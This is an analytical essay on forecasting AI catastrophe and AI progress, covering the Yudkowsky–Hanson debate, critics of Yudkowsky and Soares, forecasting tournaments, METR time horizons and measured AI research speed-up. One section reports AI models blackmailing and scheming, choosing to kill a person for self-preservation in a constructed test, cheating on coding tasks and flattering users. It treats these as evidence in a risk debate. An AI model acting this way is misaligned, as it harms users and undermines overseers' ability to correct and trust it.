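Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued along these lines in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. They were discussing I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion".

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls seeing Ray Kurzweil, the inventor, present a chart of Moore's Law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips. Kurzweil had extended the trend until a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him why the doubling would keep its old pace once such computers could do the research. He reasoned that human engineers had set that pace, so faster engineers should exceed it.

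In the simplest version of his argument, chip speeds double in 18 months while people design the chips. If the designers then run on the chips, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky did not believe that figure, and it depends heavily on how much more research each doubling needs than the last:

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for the first three doublings | What happens next |
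|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5 | No limit to speed within 36 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1 | No limit to speed within 72 months |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18 | Steady doubling |
| Three times as much | 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows |

Kurzweil answered that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the designers' abilities, which would keep the doubling steady. Yudkowsky thought this would be a strange coincidence. He also noted that Intel's investment in research had grown exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. That suggests a figure between one and two, and so some acceleration. But the calculation assumes that research speeds up as much as the chips do, and a new chip factory takes time to build however fast its designers think.

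Yudkowsky's extreme case makes the objection to the trend persuasive. Minds running a million times as fast as a human's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would get through the time between Socrates' birth and Alan Turing's death in under 21 hours. Few people would expect them to need another 18 months to design their next chip.

Yudkowsky compared extending Moore's Law past this point with relying on the Phillips curve after a policy change, the mistake Lucas described. The comparison is fair, since both patterns depend on how people behave under particular conditions. But Lucas's argument only gave economists a reason to distrust the old curve. They still had to measure how people would respond to the new policy. Yudkowsky likewise had good reason to expect the trend to break, but he had no measurement of how large the break would be.

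### Hanson's reply

Hanson also expected the future to differ from the recent past. He counted four earlier jumps in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing, he judged that another might already be due, after which the world economy would double every week or month instead of about every 15 years. But he doubted that one small project could suddenly outgrow everyone else.

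Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's category lumped together events with very different causes. His debate post *Whence Your Abstractions?* gives two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that other people died after drinking it. The other is to know that a chemical in hemlock disrupts the connection between nerves and muscles, which would be enough even if nobody had ever drunk it. A reader complained that the example made one method look childish. Another asked how much either man knew about the workings of what he was predicting. The second objection is better, because biochemists had studied many poisons but nobody had studied a self-improving AI.

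Hanson replied that everyone understands new things through abstractions, meaning general concepts drawn from older things. His own came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. He argued that new concepts are easy to invent, so people should show that theirs work on familiar cases before applying them to distant, unfamiliar ones.

Hanson also offered a test case, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he asked why a small group of AIs would do any better.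 Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a project's output improves the project's own abilities. Engelbart's tools helped his colleagues work but could not give them faster or better brains.

Each man's position has a gap. Economists tested their theories of growth on societies run by human brains, so an economy of much faster minds is outside the range of those tests. Yudkowsky's concepts were meant for such an economy but had not passed comparable tests.

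The physics and climate examples fit Hanson's rule fairly well. Fermi's team took measurements on small piles before building a large one, and scientists measured how CO2 absorbs infrared long before anyone detected global warming. Neither outcome had a precedent, but scientists had already tested the causes of both on a smaller scale.

### The pile an hour earlier

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that the world would get plenty of warning, because very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021.

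Yudkowsky replied that an almost critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, "one hour earlier". The pile's multiplication factor rose smoothly, but its behaviour changed abruptly between 0.999 and 1.001. He thought AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world.

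Christiano answered that AI systems become more useful fairly smoothly as developers make them larger and do more research. On that view, AI would overtake people as a source of progress when it was about as fast as they were, and its impact would then double in about a year, not in weeks or seconds. He argued that the gap between chimpanzees and humans arose because evolution did not select for usefulness, whereas developers aim for it.

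Fermi's pile shows that a small change in a cause can have an abrupt effect, but crossing a threshold doesn't determine how fast things grow afterwards. The reaction in the pile grew slowly enough to control because of its delayed neutrons. With AI, growth would depend on how much each round of research gained and how long it took. If each round improved the researchers' abilities by 10% and took three months, those abilities would double in about 22 months. If each round instead doubled them and took a week, people would have far less time to respond, though both cases are above the threshold.

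Fermi also anticipated the threshold, because he knew from neutron theory which measurement to follow. Yudkowsky, by contrast, predicted that world output would stay roughly on trend until the world ended abruptly, partly because regulation would keep earlier AI from transforming the economy. Years of ordinary growth would therefore be no evidence against his forecast.

### Are the causes known well enough?

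Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented their case to the general public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its developers intend (alignment), whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

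Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in 2013. He wrote that Fermi understood neutrons and uranium, while nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve an AI's thinking. He added that he meant the nuclear pile as a simple illustration, not an argument by analogy. He still hoped to answer a rougher question, whether an AI's self-improvement would fizzle out, speed up gradually or explode.

The facts Yudkowsky collected do not settle whether returns diminish. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate, which suggests that they do. But evolution did not need ten times as long for the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as for the step before, which suggests that they don't. Yudkowsky reasoned that such facts describe different inputs and that a good causal model would have to fit them all. He left building one as an open problem.

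In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a theory good enough to calculate the risk. They accept that scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids, but only because an asteroid impact is "a purely physical system". With AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it. They cite forecasters who estimate how much computing advanced AI will need by assuming that it matches the human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control.

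Critics are right that forecasts of AI catastrophe lack a theory like those used in physics and climate science, but a forecast's reliability doesn't depend only on whether the system is physical. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had a best estimate that was less than half the actual yield. Epidemiologists can work out roughly how a vaccine will affect an epidemic, even though the spread of disease depends on human behavior. It matters more whether researchers have measured the important parameters, and for AI catastrophe they haven't yet agreed on what those are.

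One of the essay's readers points out another difference from climate science. Climate scientists can forecast warming by assuming that nobody tries to prevent it, but the same baseline is hard to define for AI, because making a system do what its user wants is part of making a product that sells. Forecasters could still say what they expect if developers follow a particular safety policy, much as climate projections assume particular emissions, though they would have to describe the policy in detail. The reader's conclusion that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless therefore goes too far.

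*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, separates easy predictions from hard ones and puts the date among the hard ones. It notes that Leo Szilard could not have told the US government in 1939 that the first atomic bomb would be ready in six years. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast without a date. But Szilard knew about fission by 1939, while his 1934 forecast, made before fission was discovered, was only conditional. A critic can accept the comparison with Szilard and still think that Yudkowsky and Soares's knowledge of AI is closer to what he knew in 1934.

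### What AI behaviour adds

Since Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, developers have built AI systems whose behaviour people can study. Yudkowsky and Soares cite six examples as evidence that training gives AIs strange drives that only partly overlap with being helpful:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
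- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that people do all these things too, so the list fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without finding it plotting to kill everyone. The three have an interest in the answer, because they run an AI company, Mechanize, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

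A very powerful system that blackmailed people would be dangerous whether its drives were human or alien, so the distinction matters less than either side suggests. The list is evidence that training had effects developers failed to predict or prevent, since they did not want a model that cheats or flatters. It is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would have a lasting aim of its own and pursue it even if everyone resisted.

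Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution to get from one claim to the other. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but it produced people who love ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They expect training to produce equally unpredictable preferences in AI. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, while training directly adjusts every number in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child, who will probably disapprove of lending at interest if everyone around them does. This is a strong objection to the evolution analogy, but comparing training to raising a child is also an analogy, and a child, unlike an AI, starts with a human brain.

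Barnett and colleagues also object that we can't test a theory in time if it makes predictions only about superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour in today's systems is poor evidence about superhuman AI, because developers trained these systems to act friendly and the systems are too weak to win a conflict. A method that works on a weak AI would have to work the first time on one that could defeat us.

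Fermi had a similar problem, but he knew how measurements from piles below the threshold related to a larger one. Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable way to predict the behaviour of strong systems from that of weak ones, and neither do their critics. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep fixing problems from one version to the next, as they did with earlier chatbots, but this extrapolates from systems that could not resist correction.

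The same questions apply to the models of 2026. It would be useful to know whether harmful behaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable, and whether training it away in one setting also removes it in others. A longer list of incidents would be less informative, because it would add little to what the 2025 cases already show.

### Reference classes for a first event

If the causes are uncertain, a forecaster can use past cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work). These classes gave starting estimates of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for the chance that it causes human extinction by 2070. The table shows some of the classes and what they imply over 50 years.

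| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 0–59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

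Some of these figures depend on arbitrary choices. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions comes from the Jeffreys prior, which gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n cases without extinction. Counting seven threatening inventions in history gives 6.3%, while dividing the same history into 81 gives 0.6%.

Freitas-Groff expects critics to call this reference class tennis, but argues that the exercise still shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. The highest estimates come from treating AI as a new intelligent species, and the lowest from treating it as one more alleged threat. To choose between them, a forecaster has to decide whether AI would compete with people for resources as humans did with other animals, which is a question about causes. Freitas-Groff also cautions that the work is rough and involves many subjective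 judgements.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such classes altogether. In their view, we can't use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to predict whether anyone will build superhuman AI or lose control of it.

### Putting a number on it

Many forecasters still give a probability for such a catastrophe. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

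| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons they gave and found speculation and no quantitative models. Part of the gap between experts and superforecasters may have little to do with AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts in various fields gave a median 6% chance of extinction from any cause, while superforecasters gave 1%, so the two groups disagreed almost as much about extinction in general as about extinction from AI.

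Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, because research has found that trained forecasters tend to do better than subject experts. But superforecasters have badly underestimated the speed of AI progress at least once. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. That mistake is only indirect evidence about the danger.

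Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show who overestimates small risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart on a standard score if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A researcher could compare two forecasters who differ only on rare events by scoring those events separately. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Still, a good record on 300 other rare events would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting an AI catastrophe.

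People who defend such probabilities reply that everyone makes forecasts about AI, including those who call the risk "negligible". Readers interpret that word in different ways. A number is clearer, and it shows others how new evidence changes a forecaster's mind. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Some commentators were still writing then that Russia would not invade.

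This is a good reason to state probabilities, but a weaker reason for governments to rely on them. The forecasters on Ukraine had new evidence every week and many earlier wars for comparison.

### Doubt in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and they expect that restrictions would increase the risk. A reader replied that if forecasts about AI catastrophe are unreliable, their forecast about restrictions is too. The objection is sound because that forecast also concerns something without precedent, and they promised to argue for it in a later essay.

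Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason for treating the two sides differently. They argue that a democratic government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Someone can accept that principle and still think the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader suggested that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

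Uncertainty counts equally against near-certainty of disaster. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound. They put the chance of catastrophe from superhuman AI at 95% if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 20%. With only 2% confidence in the argument, the estimate falls to about 3%. The examples from physics and climate science are a reason not to dismiss the argument for lack of a precedent, but choosing between 20% and 2% confidence in it requires evidence about AI.

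## How have trends and causal models performed in forecasting AI progress?

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe yet, but the target dates of many forecasts of how fast AI would improve have passed. Some forecasters extended a measured trend, and others used causal models in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The trend forecasts mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The best-known causal forecast overestimated how capable AI would become, and a later model from the same group underestimated how much AI would speed up research.

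### Measuring progress in hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do each task, usually in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI model then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

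chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^b)

Task length is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model has a 20% chance of success on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute one, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. AI models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

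In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about one hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by 20 months gives

1 hour × 2^(20 ÷ 7) ≈ 7 hours

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The trend forecast had the right direction but was too low by a factor of almost four. It was still far better than a forecast of no change. The trend was off by 1.9 doublings and no change by 4.8, which gives the trend a skill of 0.60.

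Much of the error came from the choice of period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks. The last column below projects each of METR's new rates forward, starting from one hour in March 2025.

| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
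|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 9 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 117 hours |

The middle row comes closest, but nobody could have known in March 2025 which period to choose. METR also calculated these rates partly from later models.

Starting from a more recent value helped. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the long-run trend then implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, already thought the forecast was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours suggests that the forecast was more accurate than Cotra thought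 in March, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

### How much the hours mean

The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the one-hour figure was. In METR's January set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the others take. The model with a 12-hour horizon had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate in METR's time horizon trend is more dependable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift the horizons of old and new models alike, leaving the growth rate unchanged. The doubling time could change if METR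 gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

However, increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the fast growth before 2025, but not the growth since March 2025, when the longest horizon was already an hour.

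A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and developers can train AI on such tasks by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but those three were mostly about programming and mathematics. METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

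*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its research work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a large gap would remain even if those estimates were considerably wrong.

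### Who was too slow

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
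|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
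| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd's forecasts in the last two rows were higher than most people's. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 was too high, though the outcome should fall within the stated range. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

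Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast one continued. Todd also misread low test scores. On a test where progress multiplies the score, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a rise of two points and expects two more will forecast much too low.

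These misses are correlated. Reinforcement learning drove much of the progress in both programming and mathematics, so anyone who underestimated it would have been wrong on several rows of the table at once. The table is good evidence that forecasters misjudged one period of rapid progress, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate how fast AI improves.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, erred the other way. It described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, the 19 months from publication to November 2026 brought about 14 months of the scenario's progress. But the scenario underestimated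 revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

### Why would the trend bend?

Kokotajlo advises forecasters to extend a trend first and then ask why it would bend. In early 2026 the post *METR Time Horizons* did this with METR's new figures. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, and the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was that developers had been increasing spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total spending on computing, which they can't keep doing once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the total. This causal argument is sensible, but the slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's latest doubling time was still 3.6 months.

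The main reason for expecting the trend to bend upwards is that AI now helps with AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds this into its AI Futures Model, which runs in a loop:

1. AI speeds up coding at AI companies.
2. Faster coding, more computing power for experiments and better choices of experiment speed up research.
3. Research lets developers get more from the same computing power. Multiplying this gain by the computing power used for training gives "effective compute".
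4. More effective compute produces AI that is better at coding and at choosing experiments (a skill the group calls research taste), and the loop starts again.

The forecaster has to decide how much effective compute each milestone needs. The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to lose all its human software engineers. The original model used METR's time horizons to set the compute needed for this milestone. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will be quicker than the last.

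A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. It starts from an 80% horizon of 3 hours in April 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of work | August 2030 | June 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three years of work | April 2031 | December 2029 | August 2028 |

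The dates span almost three years, although every column starts from the same measurement. In the last column, the doubling times add up to at most 40 months, so even a very long required horizon would be reached by August 2029. A forecaster who expects each doubling to take less time than the last therefore has little reason to argue about the required horizon.

The group's own revisions show the same sensitivity. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, after he shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. METR's data supported the shorter doubling time, but the cut to the required horizon was a judgement Kokotajlo made after one new model impressed him.

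In August the group began to prefer another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times as fast software engineers work with AI. They extrapolate the uplift minus one. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work 5 times as fast after 18 months. Forecasters using this measure don't have to guess a required horizon, but they still have to guess how much uplift amounts to full automation.

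### A speed-up at Anthropic

A small METR team then spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, measuring the loop's effect directly, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

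The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

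Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (a twofold acceleration with 80% due to AI gives 2^0.8, or 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The 1.7 figure put AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the group's own grading put AI's abilities about five months behind that scenario. If both figures are right, AI speeds up research more than the scenario assumed for AI of that ability.

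All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They compared several methods:

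| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the level of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The causal model gives the earliest date because it includes automation speeding up progress further, but it is also the method that failed most recently. Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate is a sound way to update a model if its structure is right. When a model has given an observation less than a 4% chance, its structure may be wrong, as Kelvin's was, and the remaining runs would share that flaw. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They also filtered on a single value,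 whereas METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a speed-up from AI between 1.2 and 2.4.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the date greatly. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing the speed-up.

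### Computing power and other objections

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his position. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that we can infer little about superintelligence from even a large speed-up in AI research. To match top experts in every field, AI may need data that companies can collect only slowly, outside AI research. METR studied research at one AI company, so its report can't settle this. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts everywhere as more of the same research, and people who expect a long wait usually reject that assumption. The poor results on judgement tasks give them some support. Those results are also relevant to the earlier step of reaching a superhuman AI researcher, since designing a useful evaluation is part of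 AI research.

Tadepalli's second objection concerns experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. If experimental compute had grown to twice its usual level, the resulting speed-up would be 1.24-fold in one model. METR's 80% estimate for AI's share of a twofold acceleration leaves a factor of only 2^0.2, or 1.15, for all other causes, which experimental compute alone could exceed. Measured in doublings, it would explain less than a third of a twofold acceleration but nearly two thirds of a 1.4-fold one.

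A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more chips, so some of the extra compute may be a result of AI. The distinction still matters for a forecast because Anthropic can't keep raising experiments' share of its chips forever, so that part of the speed-up would fade.

The third dispute is over how much faster AI makes each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of up to 12 times. METR (2026) estimated it from code output instead. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code of the same quality, one standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Tadepalli calculates that at a speed-up of 7, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, and doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median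 answer was 40% of headcount, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3. But OpenAI's question compared current AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the full effect of AI is larger.

Ege Erdil, one of the three critics of Yudkowsky and Soares who run the company Mechanize, expects a longer wait than the AI Futures Project does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Part of the gap comes from the milestones, since automating the whole economy takes longer than automating AI research. But the two forecasts also differ on similar milestones, because the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI much like the kind in Erdil's 20% estimate arrives a year earlier.

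### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Time horizons alone won't soon show whether doubling times are getting shorter. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a steady doubling every 3.6 months gives about 330 hours by the end of 2027. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the figure is about 510 hours. That is a difference of a factor of 1.5, much smaller than the factor of 12 spanned by the 95% range for the model with a 12-hour horizon. METR would have a better chance of detecting a return to the old seven-month doubling, which would give about 100 hours.

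The superhuman researcher is a clearer test, because the filtered model gives a median date of February 2027. If leading AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the group's forecast will have failed. A forecast extrapolated from staff reports would not have failed by then, because it points to mid 2028.

Companies could help resolve Tadepalli's second objection by publishing how much computing power they use for experiments. If progress stays fast after growth in that computing power returns to normal, AI is probably the main cause. Repeating METR's study at other companies would show whether Anthropic is unusual. Tadepalli already sees contrary evidence in Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals' public models in 2026 even though many people thought its internal models were weaker.

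The most useful measurements for forecasting the step to superintelligence would come from work that can't be scored automatically. If AI improves at designing evaluations and choosing research directions about as fast as it improves at coding, the loop in the AI Futures Model has fewer obstacles. If the gap Naam describes keeps widening, AI could dominate the benchmarks for years before it can replace researchers.
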